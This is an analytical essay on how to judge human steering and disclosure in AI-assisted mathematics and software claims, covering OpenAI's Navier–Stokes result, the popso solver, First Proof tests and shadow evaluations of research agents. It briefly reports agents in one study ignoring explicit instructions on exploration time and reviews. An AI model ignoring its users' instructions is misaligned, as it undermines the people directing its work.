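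OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is a good case to practise on because two parties with opposite interests described the same few days in detail.

### Two ways for a fluid to break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as a propeller's. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement has four versions, and settling any of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B leave out the force and ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth. Versions C and D allow a smooth force and ask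 for a flow that breaks down.

Agents running on an unreleased model settled C and D, the versions of the problem that allow an external force, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In their solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches thin, spinning ever faster while its energy stays finite. Most experts write the problem without the force, according to Scientific American, where Joseph Howlett describes the forced version as a controversial loophole (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*).

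Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. OpenAI's agents also found a breakdown of these equations with no force applied. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge had already found one with a smooth force and published it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. A breakdown with no force is harder to find, because zero counts as a smooth force.

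Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both groups relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method stacks an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined flow breaks down, but the combined force was previously rough, which disqualified the construction for the prize. Both groups appear to have found ways to keep the force smooth.

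### OpenAI's account of the run

OpenAI says it heard a rumour on Tuesday, September 1, that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new model since August 28, and it then set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group.

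People at OpenAI steered the effort several times. They gave different groups different versions of each problem; for Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove smoothness and others looked for a breakdown. They also assigned some easier problems, including the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. That success persuaded the team that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so the team moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

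The team encouraged the groups to try diverse approaches. Later it used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts from them, including prompts for the group that found the proof. The team also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort.

The successful group produced the proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. It had around 10,000 agents running at once. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it.

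These figures are reasonably consistent. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would then be $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, estimated the cost at several million dollars.

### What Buckmaster says he heard

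Buckmaster published his own account, along with the Euler result, the night before OpenAI's announcement. He had spoken to OpenAI twice on Sunday, September 6, in calls that included Bubeck but not Alpöge. Buckmaster writes that OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. Bubeck had also told Alpöge that OpenAI had used "very little human input".

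According to Buckmaster, the story changed while he and Bubeck were talking, as team members sent Bubeck corrections and details over an internal chat. An entire team had worked on the problem. It had started with the unforced version and first set the model on easier problems, including Euler. Somebody had used Codex to write even the prompt that Buckmaster had seen, and the work had used an enormous amount of computing power.

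OpenAI's post confirms most of this, so "simply given the problem statement" can't describe the whole run, though it may have been true of one group's first prompt. The corrections during the call also suggest that Bubeck didn't yet know every detail, which is common when one person speaks for a team. Only Buckmaster reports the claim, and OpenAI's post openly describes people guiding the agents.

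"Very little human input" is harder to refute, because it could refer to how much people typed. Here are the inputs that the two accounts mention:

| Input | Kind | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the Millennium problems after a rumour | Choosing the problem | Both |
| Giving versions A to D to separate groups | Specifying | OpenAI |
| Trying easier problems, such as Euler | Choosing the problem | Both |
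| Moving agents to Navier–Stokes | Choosing the problem, pushing | OpenAI |
| Giving those agents the Euler solution | Directing | OpenAI |
| Asking for diverse approaches | Directing, but without any mathematics | OpenAI |
| Passing on the best insights with the help of Codex | Selection, directing | OpenAI, and Buckmaster mentions a prompt written with Codex |
| Huge computing power | Pushing | Both |
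| Switching to a newer version of the model | Pushing | OpenAI |
| Verifying the proof in Lean | Checking | OpenAI |

The agents had produced both the Euler solution and the insights themselves. People decided to pass them on, which may have mattered a lot even though it added no new mathematics. Picking Navier–Stokes from the six open Millennium problems supplied at most log2(6) ≈ 2.6 bits of information. Handing out all four versions of the problem gave no hint about which one would work, but it ensured that some agents worked on the forced problem. They might have overlooked it if they had received only the version that most experts write down.

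### Putting dates on the rumour

The dates come from different people, so it helps to record who vouches for each.

| Date | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge find the forced Euler breakdown | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training the new model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its effort | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI, who replies the same day | Buckmaster |
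| September 4 | A prediction that Claude has solved Navier–Stokes appears online | Woit |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find their proof | OpenAI |
| September 6 | Buckmaster and OpenAI discuss the result | Both |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had acted on "rumors on the internet". Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, looked for them and found nothing earlier than the prediction of September 4, three days too late to have prompted the effort. Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI also tried to trace the rumour. He reports, in posts reproduced in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, that none of the people spreading it could trace it to a source outside OpenAI. The effort therefore probably began with private talk, which can contain details that a public post doesn't.

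The rumour was also wrong. Nobody had solved a Millennium problem, and Glazer learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes *true*, the opposite of what OpenAI's agents later showed. Anyone who relied on it would have sent the agents to versions A and B. Its main effect was probably to persuade OpenAI that the attempt was worth millions of dollars. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone to set agents searching for it.

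The dates also show a gap in OpenAI's account. Counting back 88 hours from Saturday, September 5, gives Tuesday morning at the earliest. Adding 50 hours for the Euler solution leads to about 10 a.m. on Thursday, September 3, at the earliest. OpenAI therefore moved its agents to Navier–Stokes no earlier than the day Buckmaster wrote to the company, and the agents had the Euler solution for at most about 38 hours before they found the proof.

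Buckmaster wrote in his email that he and Alpöge were confident in work they would soon post. As he quotes it, the email did not name the equations, but fluid dynamics is his field. The reply asked for details so that OpenAI could avoid competing with them. OpenAI's post mentions contacting the pair only after the Lean check on September 6.

None of this shows that the email influenced the run. OpenAI says it made the move because of its own Euler solution, which is a sufficient reason, and the mathematician who replied may not have told the team anything. Time-stamped prompts could settle much of the question. If some groups were already working on C and D before Thursday, the email can't have suggested the forced version. If all of them started on A and B, someone would need to explain what prompted the change.

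News reports are a poor basis for such reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says OpenAI deployed the agents on August 28, which would put the start of the run four days before the rumour, but OpenAI gives that date for the start of the model's training. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* puts the Sunday call on Friday, before the agents had found the proof.

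### Does the similar method prove anything?

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had used a force. He knew of hardly anyone else taking that approach, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days given only the problem statement.

OpenAI's public comments on the similarity vary. Its post says the proofs "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that the approaches appear to be different, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means. These statements can all be true if the Navier–Stokes proofs share a broad plan but differ in detail.

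A similarity between two proofs is strong evidence of borrowing only if it would be unlikely without borrowing. Suppose we think there's a 10% chance that a team borrowed an idea from an unpublished proof. If the team's proof would resemble the unpublished one 90% of the time with borrowing and 60% of the time without it, a resemblance raises the chance of borrowing to only about 14%. But if the team's proof repeats a misprint that would appear 30% of the time with borrowing and 0.1% of the time without it, the chance rises to about 97%.

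The shared use of a force is more like the first case. Versions C and D mention the force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 166-page paper also places its construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had read Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers before publication, saw no reason in principle why their method couldn't be extended to Navier–Stokes. Two groups could therefore have started from the same published work and reached similar results.

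A resemblance to unpublished work would be stronger evidence. After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked more like an unreleased Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than like the one they had released. That was a first impression in a joking post, and outsiders can't check it without a dated copy of the unreleased proof.

### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, so OpenAI's systems had held them. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer.

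In its post, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. A company trying only to look good would have left out that admission, so its inclusion makes the rest of the post somewhat more credible.

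According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI went further a day later, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the August 15 breakthrough but not the earlier part of a collaboration that had lasted about a year. OpenAI also did not mention Alpöge's prompts in the statement.

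In his first account, Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know what the model had done or whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and was not accusing anyone. After reading OpenAI's post, he argued that the company had admitted to using training data from after August 15, because training began on August 28. But training that began on August 28 could still have used only data from before August 15.

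It would be easy to check whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on the two men's drafts. According to Axios, by default OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers type, and people with personal accounts can opt out, so the answer depends on each man's account type and privacy settings.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts, and later the proof. Buckmaster mentions seeing only one prompt. Both accounts may be right, but a private offer doesn't help other readers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI published a write-up, a paper and a repository of Lean code. These let anyone check the mathematics, but they don't record what people told the agents. Woit reports that a group formed to advise OpenAI on its mathematical results has since called for AI companies to release such details.

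The two sides also argued about whether Alpöge could be an author of a joint paper, because he works for a competitor. That dispute helps explain the bitterness, but it isn't evidence of what the agents received.

### Grading the gaps

Three unknowns could change how much credit the agents deserve.

OpenAI says that it used Codex to consolidate the most useful insights, but not whether Codex or a person decided which were useful. That choice could have been decisive if most groups were on the wrong track. An expert who recognized the one promising idea among hundreds would have contributed far more than someone who forwarded an automatic summary.

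*Did anyone know the pair's method?* Woit heard a rumour that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about their methods. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. He didn't say how he knew. This is hearsay, but OpenAI's denial doesn't quite rule it out, because people can hear about work they haven't seen. A tip to use a force would have narrowed four versions to two, which is one bit of information and could at most have doubled the chance of success. The agents' own Euler breakdown also already pointed towards C and D. A description of how to build the layers could have helped much more.

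For the period that matters most, OpenAI denies that the model learned from the drafts. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and outsiders can't check. If it did, the drafts could have supplied the central idea without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

On the evidence so far, people chose the problem, redirected the agents and passed selected results between them. Nobody has shown that a person directly supplied any of the mathematics. This is still an extraordinary achievement for the agents, but most people would not expect "simply given the problem statement" to include that kind of steering.

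The same questions apply to the forced Euler result. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and says no language model proposed it. He and Alpöge used Claude and Codex throughout, and made slow progress for most of a year before their breakthrough. A model wrote it up in what Buckmaster calls the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they verified the proof in Lean a week later.

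Buckmaster's account gives dates and credits but no prompts, so it doesn't show who had the idea behind the breakthrough. Alpöge describes his own part as "me and claude having a good time yoloing random stuff in the corner". The reasons for asking to see OpenAI's prompts also apply to Buckmaster's and Alpöge's.

### "From scratch", with comments

Software can contain clearer traces than a proof. In the autumn of 2026, Marcin Polkowski announced popso, a MILP solver written by AI. MILP solvers handle planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send to each warehouse. Polkowski said that popso was "written from scratch" and already solved more problems than HiGHS and SCIP, two established solvers. He presented it as a challenge to the idea that building a competitive solver takes a team about a decade.

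Huiberts reports in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that Benjamin Müller, who works on the rival solver COPT, pointed out that various parts of the code came from HiGHS and SCIP. Claude had also left comments showing that it had used other solvers as a direct reference.

These comments are much stronger evidence than the similar method in the Navier–Stokes case. Two independent solvers might well use the same textbook technique, but an agent is unlikely to write comments about consulting a rival's code if it never did. Anyone can delete comments, though, so their absence wouldn't have shown that popso was original. The comments show that "from scratch" was wrong, but not whether Polkowski told Claude to consult the other solvers or Claude chose to do so, much as Cursor's agents chose existing components for their browser.

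Tuning is another hidden input to the claim that popso solves more problems than its rivals. Huiberts says the developers clearly tuned it on the same problems they used to test it. Tiny changes to a solver can double or halve its running time on a particular problem, so some versions score well by luck. Suppose luck typically moves the number of solved problems by three in either direction. On average, the top scorer among 20 equally good versions will then solve about 5.6 more problems than a typical version. A reader who sees only the top scorer will mistake that luck for a real improvement. Testing on new problems from the same generator doesn't fully solve this, because much of the luck carries over to similar problems.

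### Clever Hans

A person can also give an agent the answer without noticing. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. People leaned forward slightly to watch the tapping and straightened up when it reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, didn't know he was giving a signal.

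Someone who directs an agent can do the same in writing. For example, a developer might already know that a billing program's rounding error comes from the tax table. The developer asks "Are you sure?" whenever the agent blames something else, and lets it continue when it mentions the tax table. The developer may still believe that the agent found the error alone.

Such messages can together give an agent the complete solution. Suppose a task involves five decisions with four options each, and only one of the 4^5 = 1,024 combinations works. An agent that guesses has one chance in 1,024. Now suppose a supervisor who knows the answer asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong choice, and the agent then tries an option it hasn't tried yet. The agent will always find the right combination, after 7.5 questions on average and never more than 15. The log would contain a handful of messages with no apparent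 content, and most readers would class them as pushing.

In the Navier–Stokes run, an unconscious hint would most likely have entered when OpenAI gathered the most useful insights. Someone who had heard that using a force was the right approach might find ideas involving a force more useful, without meaning to favour them. But people can leak only what they know, so if the team had heard only the rumour that Glazer traced, any unconscious hint would have pointed the agents in the wrong direction.

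A reader with the log can look for such signals by comparing how the supervisor responded to right and wrong steps. If "Are you sure?" followed nine out of ten wrong steps but one out of ten right ones, and the agent was wrong half the time, each response (including silence) gave the agent about half a bit of information. If the question followed right and wrong steps equally often, the responses gave no information. Without the log, the most useful fact is whether the person writing the messages already knew the answer.

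## Testing whether an agent can do it alone

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Similarly, a tester can remove opportunities for human help before an agent's run begins, instead of searching the finished run for signs of help.

| Condition | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the prompt before the run | Hints that somebody adds after seeing where the agent struggles | Hints in the wording of the problem |
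| Use problems whose answers are unpublished | Looking the answer up, or having met it in training | A close relative of the answer in the literature |
| Send no messages during the run | Pushing and directing by a person | Automatic messages from the harness |
| Count every attempt | Reporting only the successes | A list of unusually easy problems |
| Have outsiders judge the output | Generous grading by people who want a success | The judges' own mistakes and tastes |

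Suppose the agronomists have explained five failures of their harvest model but haven't published anything about them. They write one prompt in which only the data change from case to case, and a colleague who doesn't know the explanations checks it for hints. They start the agent once per case and send it nothing more. Researchers at another institute grade all five reports. The agronomists decide beforehand how to count a crash. If four explanations are right and the fifth run crashes, the score is 80% or 100% depending on that rule, and anyone who chooses the rule afterwards will be tempted to pick the one that gives the higher score.

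### 372 of about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

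The success rate is 372/4,000, or about 9.3%. It falls to about 5.9% if only full solutions count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, and another 27% as solved in special cases. (Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but that counts many problems twice.)

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Even if the withdrawals removed three problems from the list, the rate would still be 9.2%. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. They report that 42% of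 the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that such a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the code matches the original problem.

A single famous success doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would make the success rate about 2%, and if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result would have cost up to $100,000 including failures. The announcement would be equally consistent with 20 attempts and a success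 rate of 50%.

For the October batch, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took ChatGPT Pro roughly three hours of thinking. But the model tried nearly 11 problems for each one that produced a result. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total is about 32 hours of thinking per result.

A large batch is also better evidence of autonomy than one famous proof, which a single undisclosed hint could explain. If somebody had secretly steered 20 of the 372 successful runs, removing them would still leave 352 successes in 3,980 attempts, or 8.8%. A standard prompt also makes large-scale help unlikely, because nobody knew the key ideas for hundreds of unsolved problems and so couldn't have written them into it.

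OpenAI says that the most celebrated result of the batch, the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's work later built on, didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result took far more computing time, but it could also have taken more human steering. So writers who contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's long guidance may have been wrong about the result closest to his.

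### The selection that remains

The 9.3% rate applies to OpenAI's list of problems, and a different list would give a different rate. The results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, according to one AI-made ranking. Not all 500 were necessarily on OpenAI's list, so the model succeeded on at least 18% of those that were, about twice its overall rate. Perhaps famous problems have a richer literature to draw on, or OpenAI spent more on them.

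The number of attempts the model had at each problem also matters, and a count of solved problems doesn't show it. If the model had ten independent attempts at each problem and the problems were equally hard, a success rate of 9.3% per problem would mean only about 1% per attempt.

Reports also differ on how many results came from a single prompt. Dent says "most", while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all". If "most" means 60%, about 149 results involved more than a single prompt. If "almost all" means 95%, about 19 did. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check the rest.

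Another unknown is what the model produced for the other 3,600 or so problems. It may have reported failure, or it may have written thousands of convincing but wrong proofs that somebody filtered out. The success rate is the same in both cases, but a mathematician using the model would much prefer the first.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI's description would never pass peer review. He is right that the description is vague about the procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after feedback from Lean. He goes too far in saying that we know nothing about the failure rate, because OpenAI published the number of problems it tried, which is the best part of the disclosure.

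Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test because the model is unreleased. The group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but declined this request.

### First Proof

First Proof is a project by mathematicians who test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. For the first round, in February 2026, they took ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could work on the questions for a week.

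The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the rule that participants could give no "human mathematical input or prodding". Sumner's "believe in yourself" contained no mathematics, but it was prodding, so the zeta run would have broken this rule.

The organisers didn't enforce it, though. Some entries seemed to come from week-long conversations, with mathematicians checking the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that an internal model attempted all ten problems, and it shares the model's proof attempts. Between them, the systems solved at least six, but the Harvard Mathematics Department recalls that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much had depended on mathematicians' prompting.

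For the second round, the organisers therefore ran every test themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe:

1. Each team handed over its code, which could call only publicly available models.
2. The organisers started it on a new cloud machine with a file containing the ten problems. Nobody could send it anything further.
3. The machine shut down after 24 hours at most. There was no limit on how much text the models could generate.
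4. Two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.
5. The organisers published the solutions, the referees' reports, the code, the logs and the costs.

They describe the autonomy of the first round as "not verified" and that of the second as "near-guaranteed".

The problems came from mathematicians who had agreed not to work for AI companies during the project or discuss the problems with AI systems that might store the conversation. The organisers also let several leading models try each problem for 30 minutes beforehand. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because an AI search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Because this screening removed problems that the models found easy, the systems' scores probably understate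 how well they would do on an ordinary sample of such problems.

The wording of a problem can still reveal part of the answer. One of the ten asks for a proof that the smallest possible value of a certain quantity is √3, so the agent doesn't have to find that number. Another asks the agent to "prove or disprove" a statement, which is the kind of question a mathematician usually faces at the start of a project. Telling the agent whether the statement is true would give it one bit of information if both answers seemed equally likely, and giving it the value √3 provides much more.

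Four systems took part, and a technical failure left one of the 40 possible solutions missing. The referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven basically right. One system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about random processes. None made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT.

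Three systems solved the √3 problem without help during the run, but all of them adapted the author's published proof of a closely related theorem. Several solutions used his phrasing, some of it line by line, without citation. Before the test, he had written that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone without it might need years.

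The referees also noticed that many solutions explained the routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. Checking such a proof takes an expert, because the mistakes are most likely to be in the steps it skips.

The latest round, in October, used ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems each system passed, meaning that the referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5:

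| System | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 |

Ten problems are too few for a precise ranking. A score of seven out of ten is consistent with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%, and nine out of ten with a rate of about 60% to 98%. The gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Humanize is much too large to be explained that way.

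GPT-6 Astra's 70% also can't be compared with the 9.3% of OpenAI's batch. First Proof's problems all have a fairly short proof that somebody has already found. Nobody who had tried OpenAI's problems had solved them, and some may have no proof that anyone could find. In First Proof, though, the referees read everything the systems submitted, including the wrong proofs.

Such a test works properly only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports runs of other systems on the second round's problems after the answers were public. The researchers kept materials containing the answers out of the solving sessions and cut one system off from the web. These precautions are sensible but wouldn't help if a model's training data had included the answers.

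### A test of open-ended research

Proving a given statement is only one part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing that skill. One project from 2026 came closer to testing a whole research task.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. In these, an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper.

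The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The authors clearly rejected both results. A second model in a different harness failed in much the same way.

How the agents failed is more informative than their score. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach, though they had five days left to notice that the work was going nowhere. They also ignored explicit instructions, including how much time to spend exploring and how often to have an AI tool review their work.

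Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing both tests. Researchers judging an agent's answer to the question from their own paper may also prefer their own approach, though they know better than anyone what a good answer requires. Kirgis and colleagues chose them as judges because ordinary peer review is overstretched and depends heavily on chance.

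### Why cheap checking makes such a difference

An agent can work alone for a long time if a reliable checker, such as a compiler or Lean, can detect its mistakes. It doesn't need to judge well which approaches are promising, as long as one of them works and each attempt takes little time and compute.

Without a reliable check, more attempts help much less. Suppose an agent produces ten possible explanations for the harvest model's failures, and only one is right. A perfect check would pick it out. If the agent has to judge for itself, and it accepts a right explanation 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, it accepts on average 0.8 right explanations and 1.8 wrong ones, so only 31% of what it accepts is right. With 100 explanations and still only one right, the share drops to about 4%.

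This fits the shadow evaluations. The agents could test whether their code ran, and the engineering went well. But they abandoned the interesting version of the question too soon, a mistake that no program could detect. A supervisor could have pointed it out in one sentence on the first evening.

A reliable check also helps less if each use of it is expensive. An agent looking for a better way to train AI models can measure how well a method works, but each measurement requires training a model. A budget of a few thousand dollars allows only a limited number of experiments, so the agent must judge which ones are worth running. The measurement doesn't help much with that choice because it comes at the end of the experiment.

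A single project can also include both work that is easy to check and work that takes judgement. The agronomists can easily check whether a model halves the error on five farms, but deciding whether it has explained the dry years or only fitted those farms takes judgement. An agent could reach the target alone without answering that question, so we can't tell from a high score on METR's self-contained tasks whether an agent can run a research project.

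### The case that better models will close the gap

One objection to these results is that the tests used early agents. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. Progress is fast enough that the systems tested in the summer of 2026 are already behind the current ones six months later.

First Proof offers some support. The organisers allowed longer human proofs in each round, from five pages to eight to twelve, which probably made the problems harder. The best system still solved nine problems in October, up from six or seven in June. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. The increase therefore doesn't measure the rate of improvement, but the systems very likely did improve.

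Models' judgement may also be improving, since the newest models in METR's trial came closer to designing a useful evaluation than earlier ones. Some decisions that seem to require judgement may also turn out to be checkable. If an agent can run small experiments that predict the results of large ones, it no longer has to guess which large ones to try.

The counterargument is probably right about the direction of progress but weaker on timing, because most of the evidence comes from problems that were already stated precisely. Companies can train a model on millions of proofs and programs that a computer can grade, but they have far fewer examples of good decisions to abandon a project, and it may take years to find out whether such a decision was good. Progress on judgement could therefore be slower than progress on proofs, even if it never stops.

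Repeating the shadow evaluations would help to settle the matter. Researchers write new unpublished papers every month, so each new model can be tested on questions it has never seen. It would be useful to add a second group of agents that can receive one short message a day from the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues didn't include such a group, so their results show that the agents failed alone but not how much direction they would have needed to succeed. If one sentence on the first evening made most of the runs succeed, the gap would be much narrower than two rejections suggest. If daily advice made no difference, only a better model would help.

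## Reporting human input so that others can judge it

Few agent runs take place on sealed machines with outside referees, so usually only the people who directed a run know what went into it. Everyone else depends on what they report. ACM, a professional society for computing, used to suggest that authors write "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work". A reader of that sentence learns that someone used a model, but not what that person told it, how often it failed or who checked the result.

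### One sentence and the report that could replace it

Suppose the company with the billing program announces, "We used an AI agent to move our billing program to Rust, and our developers verified the result." Here is a fuller report of the same invented run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | The lead developer chose the billing program over the reporting tool. The goal was to pass all 400 tests and match every 2025 invoice to the cent. |
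| Model | Model X, version 4.1, at high effort throughout |
| Harness | The company's own, version 212, with four subagents and no web access. It sends "continue" when the agent stops early (9 times in the chosen attempt). |
| Material supplied | A 600-word prompt, the old program, 380 old tests and 20 new ones by a developer |
| Attempts | Five from the same prompt. Two passed, two stopped with failing tests and one crashed. |
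| Human messages | Chosen attempt: 11 in 31 hours (6 pushing, 4 directing, 1 approval). Other four: pushing only. |
| Most important message | Hour 14: "The rounding error comes from the tax table." The sender had fixed the same error in the old program in 2023. |
| Computing | $2,100 for all five attempts, including $480 for the chosen one |
| Selection | The lead developer took the shorter of the two versions that passed. |
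| Checking | A developer who had sent no messages recalculated 20 invoices, read 900 of the 14,000 lines and found no errors. |
| Records | Prompts and human messages attached with their times. The company keeps the full logs for five years. |
| Unknown | How often the agent would find the rounding error without the hint |

The one-sentence version is true, but it leaves out that one of the four attempts without the hint also passed, which shows that the agent can do the job without any directing after the prompt. The company then discarded that version because it was longer. It could make a fairly strong claim of autonomy about the discarded program, but the same claim would be false for the program in use.

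The report also gives a more realistic price of $1,050 per working version ($2,100 for two), more than double the cost of the chosen attempt alone. However, five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate or how much the hint helped.

The harness needs its own entry because it can matter more than expert help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares two attempts to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in geometry that mathematicians had already proved. GPT-6 Astra failed even with an expert guiding it, but it found a proof on its own in 20 hours when it ran in Pharos, a harness that Liu helped develop.

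A report should say how many attempts were discarded and out of what total. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave its agent Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them as right or wrong. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant, which is 6.5% of the marked solutions but 1.9% of the problems. Another 50 were correct only under a reading that missed the point, often one that made the problem trivial. For most of the 13, the answer was already in the literature, and four problems got a new full or partial solution. A company could therefore truthfully report either 63 correct solutions or 4 new ones from the same experiment.

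### Naming a tool and describing a method

Huiberts argues that a sentence such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians never needed a methods section because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, talking at a whiteboard, going for walks and writing up what they found. Now that their methods differ, Huiberts wants a full section that can easily run to a page. The example disclosure for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, falls short of this. Under the heading "AI methodology", authors only have to name the tool, briefly describe its use and list the sections it affected.

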